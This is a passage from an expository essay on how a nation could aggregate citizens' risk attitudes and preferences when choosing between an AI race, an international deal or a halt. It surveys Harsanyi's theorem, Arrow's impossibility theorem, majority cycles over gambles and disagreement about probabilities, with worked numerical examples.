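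The objection leaves the national ranking intact, because anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises has to add up utilities, whatever welfare is. A government that instead maximised expected total welfare would sometimes choose a gamble that every citizen rejected, because it would ignore their dislike of risk. But the objection does weaken the moral case for equal weights. Giving everyone's welfare equal weight is an attractive ideal, but it is less clear why utilities that merely describe choices should count equally.

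Harsanyi's theorem also links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. If utility is the square root of welfare, two people with 5 units of welfare each have a total utility of 4.47, while one person with 10 and another with none have a total of 3.16. The nation therefore prefers the equal distribution, although total welfare is the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that, under Harsanyi's premises, the right attitude to risk in welfare determines the right attitude to inequality in welfare. Risk neutrality leads to utilitarianism, and risk aversion leads to giving priority to people who are worse off.

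### Fair chances

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that the nation's ranking follows expected utility. Epstein and Segal (1992) retell his example in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. A government has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical people, and it considers the two possible results equally good. It can give the good to the first person or toss a coin to decide who gets it. Expected utility requires the government to be indifferent between these policies, because it considers both results of the toss equally good. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both people a fair chance.

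Courts have reasoned this way. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said the crew should have chosen the victims by lot.

If Diamond is right, a nation can prefer a gamble to every one of its possible results. No utility function can represent this preference, because a gamble's expected utility is an average of the utilities of its results and cannot be higher than all of them. If a government drew lots between two regions for the gains from AI, an analyst might conclude that it liked risk, when it only wanted to be fair.

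Harsanyi replied that governments should meet the same standards of rationality as individuals. Sen pointed out that this assumes an answer to the disputed question of what those standards are. Harsanyi also argued that people's genes and circumstances are already a matter of chance, and he saw no reason why a lottery run by officials would be fairer than this natural one. A coin toss raises a practical difficulty too. If a toss is fair because both people have equal claims, their claims are still equal afterward, so it seems that the government should ignore the result and toss again, and never give the good to anyone.

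Epstein and Segal answer that the first toss changes the claims. Once both people have had an equal chance and one has won, the fair thing is to give the winner the good. They keep the ex ante Pareto principle but replace expected utility for the nation with two weaker conditions. If the nation is indifferent between two options and some citizens disagree about them, it must prefer an even toss between the options to either one. And if it is indifferent between two options, it must also be indifferent between a lottery that gives the first a one-third chance and the second a two-thirds chance, and the lottery with those chances reversed.

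These conditions, together with some technical ones, imply that the nation's ranking depends on a quadratic function of the citizens' expected utilities. A simple example is the product of two people's expected utilities. If the good is worth 1 to whoever receives it, giving it to the first person scores 1 × 0 = 0, while the toss scores ½ × ½ = ¼.

A different response keeps expected utility and counts a fair chance as part of what a person receives. Fleurbaey notes that the toss is then better because losing after a fair toss differs from never having had a chance. This reconciles Harsanyi's theorem with Diamond's example, but it makes the theorem harder to apply, because the utility of losing the race would depend on how the nation had decided to enter it.

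### More cautious citizens and a more cautious nation

Harsanyi's theorem explains Hayashi's finding that only a kind of dictatorship satisfies both the ex ante Pareto principle and the requirement that a nation become more risk-averse when all its citizens do.

The proof relies on the fact that one person can count as more risk-averse than another only if both rank sure outcomes the same way. Otherwise, the one who refuses a gamble might just like the sure outcome more than the other does.

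Hayashi groups possible populations into classes. Two populations belong to the same class if each citizen ranks their own sure outcomes the same way in both, so that only attitudes to risk can differ. If people care only about their own money and want more of it, all populations of a given size belong to one class, whatever their citizens' attitudes to risk.

Now take any two populations in this class in which nobody likes risk. A population of risk-neutral people is less risk-averse than either, so Hayashi's requirement makes its nation less risk-averse than both of theirs. All three nations must therefore rank sure distributions of money in the same way. Since this is true for any two populations, every nation in the class must share that ranking.

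By Harsanyi's theorem, each nation's utility is a weighted sum of its citizens' utilities. Suppose two citizens have equal weight and are risk-neutral, so that their utility equals their wealth. A sure split of 100 and 0 then totals 100, while 45 each totals 90, so the nation prefers the unequal split. If both citizens have square-root utility instead, the totals are 10 and 13.4, and the nation prefers the equal split. This change in the ranking of sure distributions violates Hayashi's requirement. Other positive weights lead to the same kind of conflict for other distributions, so only one citizen can have a positive weight. It must also be the same citizen throughout the class, because giving all the weight to someone else would change the ranking too.

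The same conflict explains the earlier case in which more cautious citizens made their nation choose the race. Hayashi shows that such reversals are not rare coincidences, and that the more unequal the sure outcome is, the more gambles they affect.

In the three-group nation, the choice at even odds would then depend on which group that one citizen belonged to, so it would not reflect a national attitude.

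The first of Hayashi's two options lets citizens' attitudes to risk affect how the nation ranks sure distributions, as some earlier economic models of taxation do. But citizens' caution then doesn't always favour the deal, and can favour the race if the wealth from the deal would go to a few people.

The other response is to deny that attitudes to risk are mere matters of taste, but this casts doubt on the ex ante Pareto principle even when everyone agrees about the probabilities. Hayashi adds that part of the problem comes from requiring the nation's ranking to follow expected utility, which ties the nation's aversion to risk to its aversion to inequality.

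### Judging the final distribution

Philosophers and economists who care about inequality disagree about when to measure it. Some use an ex ante criterion, calculating each citizen's expected utility and then assessing how equal these are. Others use an ex post criterion, assessing the distribution of utility in each possible outcome and then averaging the results. Harsanyi's sum is the same either way, because the sum of citizens' expected utilities equals the expected value of their total utility.

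Mongin and Pivato give an example in which the two approaches conflict. One policy gives Ann a utility of 3 and Bob a utility of 1 for certain. Another gives one of them 4 and the other 0, with even odds of who gets which. The ex ante approach favours the second policy, which gives both people an expected utility of 2. The ex post approach favours the first, because its final distribution is less unequal.

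Fleurbaey finds a serious fault in both the ex ante and the ex post approaches. Suppose climate change will enrich either the cold regions or the hot ones and ruin the others. If everyone's expected utility stays the same, the change is harmless by an ex ante criterion, although the result is certain to be terribly unequal. The usual ex post criteria apply a concave function to each person's utility, which can make a nation too cautious even when there is no inequality. Suppose a gamble gives everyone a utility of 100 or everyone a utility of 0, with even odds. Each citizen values it at 50, but its value is only 25 under a criterion that averages the square roots of utilities, so it ranks below a certain 30 for everyone.

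Fleurbaey proposes a criterion that avoids both faults. It converts each possible final distribution into the level of utility that would be equally good if everyone had it, then averages these levels across outcomes. If citizens are equally well off in every outcome, this average is their own expected utility. The criterion penalises inequality within an outcome. For example, if the level is found by averaging the square roots of citizens' utilities and squaring the result, utilities of 4 and 0 are only as good as 1 each.

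The table applies these criteria to the three-group nation. The egalitarian criteria use square roots, and a person with 1 unit of resources has a utility of zero.

| How to rank the race and the deal | Chance of winning above which the race is better |
|---|---|
| Sum of logarithmic utilities | 83% |
| Sum of utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 | 55% |
| Ex ante egalitarian | 80% |
| Usual ex post egalitarian | 88% |
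| Fleurbaey's criterion | 85% |

In this nation, the choice between Harsanyi's sum and a moderately egalitarian criterion matters much less than the choice of scale. More concern for equality also doesn't always strengthen the case for the deal. If Fleurbaey's criterion depended only on whoever was worst off in each outcome, the threshold would fall to 73%, because the poor wage earners would gain from a victory.

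Any criterion that gives weight to final inequality has to give up part of the ex ante Pareto principle. Suppose a fair coin toss will give one person a utility of 4 and the other nothing, and the alternative is 2 each. Both people are indifferent, but Fleurbaey's criterion ranks the equal outcome higher. Fleurbaey argues that their indifference deserves little respect because it rests on ignorance. We already know that one of them will be badly off, and someone who knew how the coin would land could tell that person to choose the sure 2. For the same reason, Fleurbaey would reject the step in Harsanyi's proof that treats the shared toss and the opposed toss as equally good. The shared toss gives Ann and Bob the same result, while the opposed toss is certain to leave one worse off than the other.

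Fleurbaey's approach also offers a way around Hayashi's result, at least if all citizens have the same attitude to risk. One can use a fixed view of inequality to convert each distribution of wealth into an equally good equal one, and only then apply the citizens' utility curve. Suppose a society must choose between a sure split of 100 and 0 and an even gamble between 40 each and 50 each. A society that doesn't mind inequality treats the split as 50 each and prefers it to the gamble. A society that judges inequality by averaging the square roots of people's wealth treats the split as 25 each and prefers the gamble. Both choices stay the same however cautious the citizens are. Greater caution among citizens then makes the nation more cautious without changing its view of inequality. However, the nation will sometimes go against every citizen's preference. The society that averages square roots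 would rather give two risk-neutral citizens a sure 30 each than let them toss a coin for who gets 100 and who gets nothing, although both would prefer the toss.

Another drawback of Fleurbaey's criterion is that the nation can no longer assess a risk by looking only at the people who face it. Suppose Ann can have a sure utility of 2 or an even chance of 4 or 0, while Bob has 2 whatever happens. Ann is indifferent and Bob is unaffected, but the criterion counts against the gamble because it would make them unequal. How strongly it does so depends on how well off Bob is, or on how well off he was if he has already died.

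Fleurbaey proves that avoiding this leads back to Harsanyi's weighted sum. Suppose the nation respects the preferences of any group whose members share a risk equally while everyone else's position is certain, and never prefers an option that is sure to turn out worse. It must then rank gambles by a weighted sum of expected utilities, apart from ties. Someone who rejects the sum out of concern for inequality must therefore either accept that the case for racing could depend on how well Americans lived in 1900, or leave out the dead and let the ranking change as people die.

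## Voting on gambles and Arrow's impossibility theorem

Harsanyi's sum needs welfare weights and units of utility that citizens' preferences do not determine. A nation would not have to choose them if it could build its ranking from the citizens' rankings alone, for example by majority vote. In the nation of owners, wage earners and exposed citizens, a majority vote gives a clear answer because there are only two options, but with a third it might not.

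### A cycle over the race, the deal and a halt

Suppose the third option is a halt, in which both countries stop developing more advanced AI. Three groups of equal size rank the options differently.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | Race | Deal | Halt |
| Dealmakers | Deal | Halt | Race |
| Abstainers | Halt | Race | Deal |

Hawks think that AI is safe enough and that their country should lead. They prefer a deal to a halt because a deal would still make the country rich, while a halt would waste the opportunity. Dealmakers also want the wealth, but they expect a race to end in war or a serious accident, so they would prefer a halt to a race. Abstainers fear the technology most and want a halt. If someone is going to build it anyway, they would rather race than make a deal, because they want their own country to control it and expect the rival to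 use a deal to catch up secretly.

Hawks and abstainers prefer the race to the deal. Hawks and dealmakers prefer the deal to a halt. Dealmakers and abstainers prefer a halt to the race. Each majority contains two thirds of the nation. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though every citizen's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

Suppose a parliament votes on two of the options and then puts the winner against the third. If it starts with the race and the deal, the race wins and then loses to the halt. If it starts with the deal and the halt, the deal wins and then loses to the race. If it starts with the halt and the race, the halt wins and then loses to the deal. The option left for the second vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the policy.

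Citizens can respond by voting against their real preferences. When the first vote is between the race and the deal, hawks who vote honestly end up with a halt, their last choice. If they vote for the deal instead, the deal wins both rounds. Anyone who took these votes as sincere would conclude that two thirds of the nation preferred the deal to the race, when in fact two thirds preferred the race.

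### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other rule would do better than majority voting. A rule, in Arrow's sense, takes one ranking from each citizen, possibly with ties, and produces a ranking for the nation. Arrow wanted it to meet five conditions, given here as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014):

1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of citizens' rankings.
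2. **Social ordering.** The result is always a complete and consistent ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. **Weak Pareto.** If every citizen strictly prefers one option to another, so does the nation.
4. **Nondictatorship.** There is no citizen whose strict preferences the nation shares in every possible combination of rankings.
5. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If every citizen ranks two options the same way in two combinations, the nation must also rank those two options the same way in both.

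Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options and a finite number of citizens. Majority voting meets every condition except the second.

The proof shows that any rule meeting the other four conditions must have a dictator. A group "prevails" on a pair of options if the nation adopts the group's preference even when everyone else has the opposite one.

A group that prevails on one pair of options gets its way on every pair. Suppose a group prevails in ranking the race above the deal. Suppose also that its members rank the race first, the deal second and a halt last, while everyone else ranks the deal above both the race and a halt. The nation ranks the race above the deal because the group prevails, and the deal above a halt because everyone agrees, so it must rank the race above a halt. This holds however the other citizens rank the race against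 a halt, so by independence the group always gets its way on that pair. Similar arguments cover the remaining pairs.

Any group of two or more citizens that gets its way on every pair contains a smaller group that also does. Suppose such a group is divided in two, with one part holding the hawks' ranking, the other the dealmakers', and everyone outside the group the abstainers'. Both parts prefer the deal to a halt, so the nation does too. If the nation also ranks the race above a halt, the hawks have prevailed against everyone else. If it doesn't, it ranks a halt at least as high as the race, and therefore the deal above the race, so the dealmakers have prevailed against everyone else. Either way, a smaller group prevails on one pair and therefore gets its way on all of them. The whole population gets its way on every pair by the Pareto condition, so repeating the division from there eventually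 leaves a single citizen who does, and that citizen is a dictator.

A nation could relax the second condition by requiring only strict preferences, not ties, to be consistent. But Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that this gives power to an oligarchy. The nation strictly prefers one option to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and each oligarch can veto any strict preference.

### Nations whose preferences cause no trouble

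Arrow proved that no rule works for every combination of rankings, but a particular nation may have a combination for which majority voting gives a consistent ranking. If the abstainers trusted the rival a little more and made the deal their second choice, the deal would beat both the race and a halt by two to one. A halt would also beat the race, so the majority would rank the deal first, a halt second and the race third. The political scientist William Riker argued that Arrow's theorem makes government by the will of the people an incoherent idea, but that conclusion does not follow from the theorem.

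Paul Samuelson went further and denied that the theorem applied to his approach to social welfare, which starts from the preferences people actually have. The independence condition restricts how the nation's ranking under one set of preferences can differ from its ranking under another. Someone who wants to know only what today's Americans prefer can reasonably ask why the answer should constrain what the nation would prefer if its citizens had different opinions.

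This defence does not help much if today's citizens are the hawks, dealmakers and abstainers. Any rule that treats all citizens alike and all options alike must produce a three-way tie between the race, the deal and a halt, because each option is ranked first by one group, second by another and third by the remaining one. Independence would then require a tie between the race and the deal whenever hawks and abstainers preferred the race and dealmakers preferred the deal, even if nobody was considering a halt and despite the two-thirds majority for the race.

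With only two options, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions and avoids cycles. But there are many possible deals, and many ways to divide the gains from each at home. Suppose three equal groups vote on how to divide 15 units, and each wants as much as possible for itself. A division of 5, 5 and 5 loses to one of 7, 7 and 1. That loses to 9, 2 and 4, which loses to 5, 5 and 5. Putting a single division on the ballot would prevent the cycle, but it would give a lot of power to whoever chose it.

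### Majority votes on gambles

Arrow's theorem assumes that citizens can rank the options in any order, but citizens who follow expected utility have less freedom when the options include gambles, because their utilities for sure outcomes determine how they rank every gamble. Their choices between gambles also reveal how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. For example, someone who would give up a certain deal for a 90% chance of a halt and a 10% chance of a race likes the deal less than someone who would refuse. Gambles might therefore seem to make a national ranking easier to find.

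Zeckhauser (1969), in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, showed that allowing votes on gambles can make it harder to find an option that beats every other by majority vote. In his example, a club has fifty football fans, fifty ballet fans and one member who loves musical comedy. The football fans like the musical slightly more than the ballet, and the ballet fans like it slightly more than football. The musical therefore wins a majority against either alternative, although almost everyone finds it nearly as bad as their last choice. If the club can also vote on a coin toss between football and ballet, the toss beats the musical by 100 votes to 1.

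The toss is not stable either. If the musical lover prefers football to ballet, 51 members would rather have football for certain than the toss. But the musical beats football, and the toss beats the musical, so the votes form a cycle. Zeckhauser proved that no gamble can win a majority against every sure option and every other gamble. If a gamble has two possible results, the one that wins a direct vote against the other also beats the gamble. A gamble with three possible results loses to a gamble with two.

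The same thing can happen in the nation where abstainers have made the deal their second choice, so that majority preferences over the three sure options contain no cycle. Suppose each group values its first choice at 100 and its last at 0, and the deal is worth 40 to hawks and 20 to abstainers. A government proposes talks that have a 40% chance of producing a halt and otherwise lead to a race. The talks are worth 60 to hawks and 40 to abstainers, so both groups prefer them to the deal. But dealmakers and abstainers prefer a certain halt to the talks, and hawks and dealmakers prefer the deal to a halt, so majority preferences now form a cycle.

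With one voter of each kind, no gamble on the extremes can defeat the deal if the hawk's and the abstainer's values for it add up to more than 100. If those values are 70 and 60, the hawk will prefer a gamble only if it gives more than a 70% chance of a race, and the abstainer only if it gives more than a 60% chance of a halt, and no gamble offers both. Zeckhauser describes such voters as averse, in some sense, to the risk of getting their worst option. This aversion among citizens makes a coherent national choice possible, but it need not resemble caution about money.

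### Utilities that nobody can compare

A nation could replace voting with a rule that uses the citizens' utilities. Samuelson conjectured in 1967 that Arrow's result would still hold, and Schmeidler and Kalai (1977) proved him right in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*. The proof assumes that the citizens and the nation all follow expected utility, that there are at least four sure outcomes, and that the rule must handle every possible set of utilities. The AI race has enough outcomes if they are victory, defeat, a deal and a halt.

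Utilities do not help because each citizen's zero and unit are arbitrary. Suppose one citizen likes the deal far more than defeat, while another likes it only slightly more. If we consider only these two outcomes, we can rescale both citizens' utilities so that defeat is worth 0 and the deal 1, which makes the citizens indistinguishable. To tell them apart, we need a third outcome, such as victory, and must ask each citizen what chance of victory, with defeat otherwise, would be as good as the deal. Under independence, the nation cannot use that information when it compares the deal with defeat.

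Schmeidler and Kalai also required continuity, which roughly means that small changes in citizens' preferences cannot cause jumps in the nation's. They report in their abstract that the result fails without it. But according to Brandl and Brandt's *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), Hylland pointed out in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (1980) that the proof does not need continuity. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but on either account a rule could escape the theorem only by reacting abruptly to tiny changes of opinion.

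This is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, which applies to one set of preferences at a time and allows the weights to change when the preferences do. The impossibility arises when independence links the nation's rankings across different sets of preferences.

Brandl and Brandt asked which preferences citizens could have if a rule was to respect Pareto and independence and treat all citizens equally. If citizens follow expected utility, each must divide the outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones and make no further distinctions. The only suitable rule is then approval voting, which scores each outcome by the share of citizens who accept it. Suppose 60% of citizens accept victory, 50% accept the deal and 5% accept defeat. The race's score is the average of 60 and 5, weighted by the chances of victory and defeat, so the race beats the deal if the chance of victory is above about 82%.

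None of the citizens has a risk attitude, although the nation appears to have one. A person who sees only two levels of quality, acceptable and unacceptable, always chooses the gamble with the highest chance of an acceptable outcome. A person can be cautious or bold only if they see a middle outcome that they can compare with a gamble between the best and the worst.

Brandl and Brandt also consider citizens who do not follow expected utility. The largest set of preferences that can be combined under Arrow's conditions, given some assumptions about how varied the preferences are, contains people who prefer whichever of two gambles is more likely to give them the better result. Anyone in this set who ranks victory above the deal and the deal above defeat will choose the race once the chance of winning passes 50%, however terrible defeat would be. The threshold in the Forethought example was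 92%.

A single person who chooses this way can also have circular preferences. Suppose someone ranks victory first, then the deal, then a halt, and finally defeat. They prefer a certain halt to a race with a 40% chance of victory, since the halt gives the better result 60% of the time. They prefer that race to a deal that has a 60% chance of holding and otherwise ends in defeat, because the race does better 40% of the time and worse only 36% of the time. Yet they prefer the uncertain deal to the halt, since the deal does better 60% of the time.

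Brandl and Brandt accept these circular rankings, and argue that people wrongly equate rationality with consistent rankings. If a nation can choose any mixture of the available options, their rule always selects one that no other mixture beats. For the hawks, dealmakers and abstainers, it selects a lottery with a one-third chance each of the race, the deal and a halt. That may be a fair way to settle a deadlock, but a circular ranking can't assign a certainty equivalent to every gamble, so it doesn't give a leader a national risk attitude to follow.

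### Bringing back strength of preference

The economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to allow rules that use comparisons between one person's gains and another's. Adding up utilities then satisfies independence, because the size of each citizen's gain is a direct input to the rule. Arrow had excluded such comparisons because he thought adding one person's utility to another's made no sense.

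Suppose each group rates its worst option 0 and its best option 1, and that hawks rate the deal 0.9, dealmakers rate a halt 0.5 and abstainers rate the race 0.2. If these scales are comparable, the totals are 1.2 for the race, 1.9 for the deal and 1.5 for a halt, so the circle disappears and the deal wins. But if the abstainers have three times as much at stake as each of the other groups, a halt wins with 3.5. The choice therefore depends on how the groups' stakes compare, which the citizens' rankings don't show.

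Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, instead keep most of Arrow's approach but weaken independence, so that the nation's preferences can reflect how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. They prove that only one rule satisfies their weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. This rule, which Karni and Weymark defend, sets each citizen's utility at 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best, then adds up the citizens' utilities.

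Under this rule, an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose someone proposes a pre-emptive strike on the rival's data centres. Dealmakers find the idea so appalling that the differences between the other three options look small by comparison.

| | Race | Deal | Halt | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dealmakers, before the proposal | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | |
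| Dealmakers, after the proposal | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Abstainers | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total before the proposal | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | |
| Total after the proposal | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.95 | 0.5 |

The deal wins before the proposal and the race wins after it, although nobody has changed their mind about the race, the deal or a halt. A nation that used this rule would need to agree in advance on a list of outcomes, and a hawkish official would have a reason to add horrifying ones. Dhillon and Mertens keep a weaker safeguard, which Brandl and Brandt explain. The nation must still ignore an unavailable option if every citizen considers it exactly as good as some available one, but the strike does not meet this condition.

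The rule also rewards lying. The deal is the abstainers' least preferred option, and before the proposal they could get the race instead by claiming that the race was worth 0.95 to them. The political scientist Iain McLean defends independence for this reason, warning that voting methods without it are open to gross manipulation.

Arrow defended the independence condition on the grounds that we can observe people's preferences only among available options, but this doesn't justify ignoring a third option that is available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the American presidential election of 2000, in which Ralph Nader was on the ballot, so voters' opinions of him were as observable as those of George W. Bush and Al Gore. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames the condition on an uncritical use of logical positivism, the philosophy that only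 observable claims are meaningful, and thinks it led many economists to abandon the theory of social welfare too soon. Dropping independence seems reasonable for a decision about AI, since how strongly people feel about the deal surely matters. But the nation's attitude to risk will then depend partly on which other outcomes people are considering.

### Citizens who differ along one line

A nation can keep independence and avoid comparing utilities if its citizens disagree in an orderly way. Suppose we can arrange them in a line so that, for every pair of options, everyone who prefers one stands to the left of everyone who prefers the other. Economists call such preferences single-crossing. If the number of citizens is odd, the majority's ranking is then consistent and identical to that of one representative voter, according to the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*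 (2022). This voter is the median citizen, who stands in the middle of the line. For any pair of options, everyone on at least one side of the median citizen shares that citizen's preference, and together they form a majority.

The median citizen is on the winning side of every vote but is not a dictator in any objectionable sense, because someone else could be the median if opinions changed.

Hawks, dealmakers and abstainers cannot form such a line. The group in the middle would have to agree with at least one of the others on every pair of options, but each group disagrees with both others on one pair. Only dealmakers prefer the deal to the race, only abstainers prefer a halt to the deal, and only hawks prefer the race to a halt.

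The line always exists if victory, the deal and defeat are the only outcomes and everyone ranks them in that order. Citizens then differ only in the chance of winning above which they prefer the race to the deal, so we can order them by this threshold. In the nation of owners, wage earners and exposed citizens, the thresholds are 42%, 28% and 94%. The median is 42%, so the majority ranks every gamble on these three outcomes as an owner would. This gives the nation a complete and consistent risk attitude without transfers or welfare weights. However, it does not reflect how much the exposed citizens stand to lose. Their threshold could rise from 94% to 99.9% without changing the majority's ranking. The majority favours the race above a 42% chance of winning, whereas Harsanyi's sum with equal weights is higher for the race only above 83%.

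More outcomes make it much harder to form a line, even if citizens differ only in how cautious they are. Suppose three citizens agree about the odds and would each receive the same amounts. They can choose between three policies:

- The race gives an even chance of 10,000 units or 1 unit.
- A large deal gives 5,000 units with a probability of 90%. Otherwise the rival cheats, which leaves 0.1 units.
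- A small deal, with strict inspections, gives 1,000 units for certain.

The table shows the certainty equivalent of each policy for a risk-neutral citizen, a citizen with logarithmic utility, and a very cautious citizen whose utility is −1/*x*.

| | Race | Large deal | Small deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral citizen | 5,000.5 | 4,500 | 1,000 |
| Logarithmic citizen | 100 | 1,695 | 1,000 |
| Very cautious citizen | 2 | 1 | 1,000 |

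The risk-neutral and very cautious citizens both prefer the race to the large deal, the first because the prize is larger and the second because being cheated is worse than losing. The risk-neutral and middle citizens prefer the large deal to the small one, and the middle and very cautious citizens prefer the small deal to the race. The majority therefore has no consistent ranking, although everyone would put these citizens in the same order from bold to cautious.

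*Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) traces the standard definition of "less risk-averse" to the economist Menahem Yaari. The definition compares people by their willingness to give up a sure outcome for a gamble. Ranking citizens by caution is therefore enough for an orderly vote when one of the two options is certain, but not when both are risky, as the race and the large deal are.

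Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2022), in *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments*, found the condition that makes citizens single-crossing over all gambles. Let *L* and *H* be the citizens at the two ends of the line. After a suitable choice of zero and unit for each person, the utility of every citizen *i* must be a weighted average of theirs:

*uᵢ*(*x*) = *λᵢu_H*(*x*) + (1 − *λᵢ*)*u_L*(*x*)

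The weight *λᵢ* lies between 0 and 1 and never falls along the line from *L* to *H*. The logarithmic citizen fails this condition because no mixture of the other two citizens' curves produces a logarithm. The condition closely resembles the one Jackson and Yariv found for a representative agent when everyone shares the same outcome, since in both cases every citizen's curve must combine the same two curves.

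Kartik and colleagues call their condition "quite stringent". Suppose each citizen has an ideal speed of AI development, and their dissatisfaction with any other speed is its distance from that ideal, raised to some power. These citizens have an obvious order, from those who want the slowest development to those who want the fastest, but the condition holds only if the power is 2.

### Fear of the rival and fear of the technology

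To test whether opinion on AI could meet this condition, suppose that citizens judge policies by their benefits, the threat from the rival and the danger from the technology. They agree on each policy's scores but differ in how much they fear the rival (*a*) and the technology (*b*). A policy's utility is its benefit, minus *a* times the threat, minus *b* times the danger. The scores below are invented and describe a country that expects to win the race and doubts that its rival would keep to a deal.

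| | Benefit | Threat from the rival | Danger from the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Deal | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Halt | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who fears only the rival (*a* = 3, *b* = 0) has the hawks' ranking. Someone who fears only the technology (*a* = 0, *b* = 2) has the dealmakers', and someone who fears both (*a* = 5, *b* = 2) has the abstainers'. Two ordinary fears are therefore enough to produce the cycle without anyone being confused or misinformed.

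We can plot each citizen as a point, with fear of the rival on one axis and fear of the technology on the other. If the outcomes differ enough in all three respects, the condition of Kartik and colleagues holds only if all the points lie on one straight line. It would hold, for example, if each additional unit of fear of the rival always came with half a unit less fear of the technology. A tendency for people who fear one to worry less about the other is not enough. If three groups of equal size do not lie on a line, some set of three gambles will produce a cycle, though the nation may not face those gambles.

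Real opinion is probably not this tidy. A person can think that advanced AI might escape human control and also that a hostile government would misuse it, and holding one belief doesn't determine whether they hold the other. Some people also fear what their own government would do with a decisive lead, as Katzke and Futerman do, which adds a third axis. A poll that asks only whether AI is developing too fast cannot settle the matter, because it doesn't measure these fears separately in the same people.

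The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Christian List and others suggesting that deliberation can make preferences more nearly single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when everyone arranges the options along the same line and likes them less the further they are in either direction from a personal favourite. If citizens came to see the choice as one of speed, with a halt at one end, the race at the other and the deal in between, the abstainers could no longer rank the deal last, and majority preferences over the three policies would be consistent. But single-peaked preferences over sure options do not prevent majority cycles over gambles, as Zeckhauser's club shows.

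## Disagreement about the odds

Almost every calculation so far has assumed that all citizens agree on the chance of winning the race, and Forethought's example assumes that the two governments also agree on the odds. Real citizens would disagree. Dealmakers expect a race to end in war or a serious accident, while hawks think AI is safe enough, and their disagreement is partly about facts.

Small differences of this kind can change which option a citizen prefers. A citizen with logarithmic utility who gives their country a 95% chance of winning prefers the race to an even split of the 10,000 units. If they also come to believe there is a 3% chance of a catastrophe as bad as defeat before either side can win, they prefer the split.

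Nobody can settle such disputes by consulting a record of earlier AI races. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) says it is unclear whether objective probabilities exist for one-off events, such as a hypothetical war in 2060. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, note that predictions about climate change vary despite a remarkable body of solid science. Expected utility theory allows for such disagreement. In Leonard Savage's 1954 version, each person calculates with their own subjective probabilities, and rational people can have different ones.

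If citizens disagree only about values, a nation can add up their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If they disagree only about the odds, it can average their probabilities. Suppose all citizens have logarithmic utility and hold fixed fractions of the nation's resources, so that each prefers the race if they put the chance of winning above 92%. If 60% of them put it at 95% and the rest at 20%, a majority prefers the race. The average estimate is 65%, so a nation that used it would prefer the deal. A nation that averages can therefore go against a majority of its citizens, but not against all of them, because if everyone's estimate is above 92%, the average is too.

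### Agreement for opposite reasons

This safeguard can fail when citizens disagree about both values and odds. Suppose a race will end either in dominance for the nation or in a stalemate. Half of the citizens support dominance and expect it. The other half oppose dominance, perhaps because they fear what their government would do with it, and expect a stalemate. Both halves value the deal at 0.8.

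| | Chance of dominance | Value of dominance | Value of stalemate | Value of the race | Value of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Opponents | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Nation, using averages | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Every citizen prefers the race, so the ex ante Pareto principle requires the nation to prefer it. But a nation that averages its citizens' beliefs and values prefers the deal by a wide margin. The race is worth 0.9 to the supporters and 0.1 to the opponents if the supporters are right about the odds, and the reverse if the opponents are right. No single probability makes the race better than the deal for everyone, because the supporters need it to be above 80% and the opponents below 20%.

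The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives the example of a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end their country's backward traditions. The others want it because they expect it to make life a little more convenient without threatening those traditions. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an international organisation no reason to pay for the bridge.

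In Savage's theory, if two people assign different probabilities to the same events and rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite orders, there are infinitely many pairs of options on which they agree for opposite reasons.

### Why no national probability fits

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered groups that form their probabilities only from the members' probabilities and their utilities only from the members' utilities. They required a group to adopt any probabilities all members share and to respect unanimous preferences between options. They proved that only a dictatorship over beliefs, in which the group copies one member's probabilities, meets these requirements.

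In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) found a similar conflict without assuming that the group handles beliefs and values separately, or that one rule must work for every possible set of preferences. If citizens differ enough from one another, and both they and the nation follow Savage's theory, the ex ante Pareto principle leads to some form of dictatorship. If the nation must also side with any citizen whose preference nobody opposes, as in Harsanyi's theorem, no national ranking is possible, not even a dictator's.

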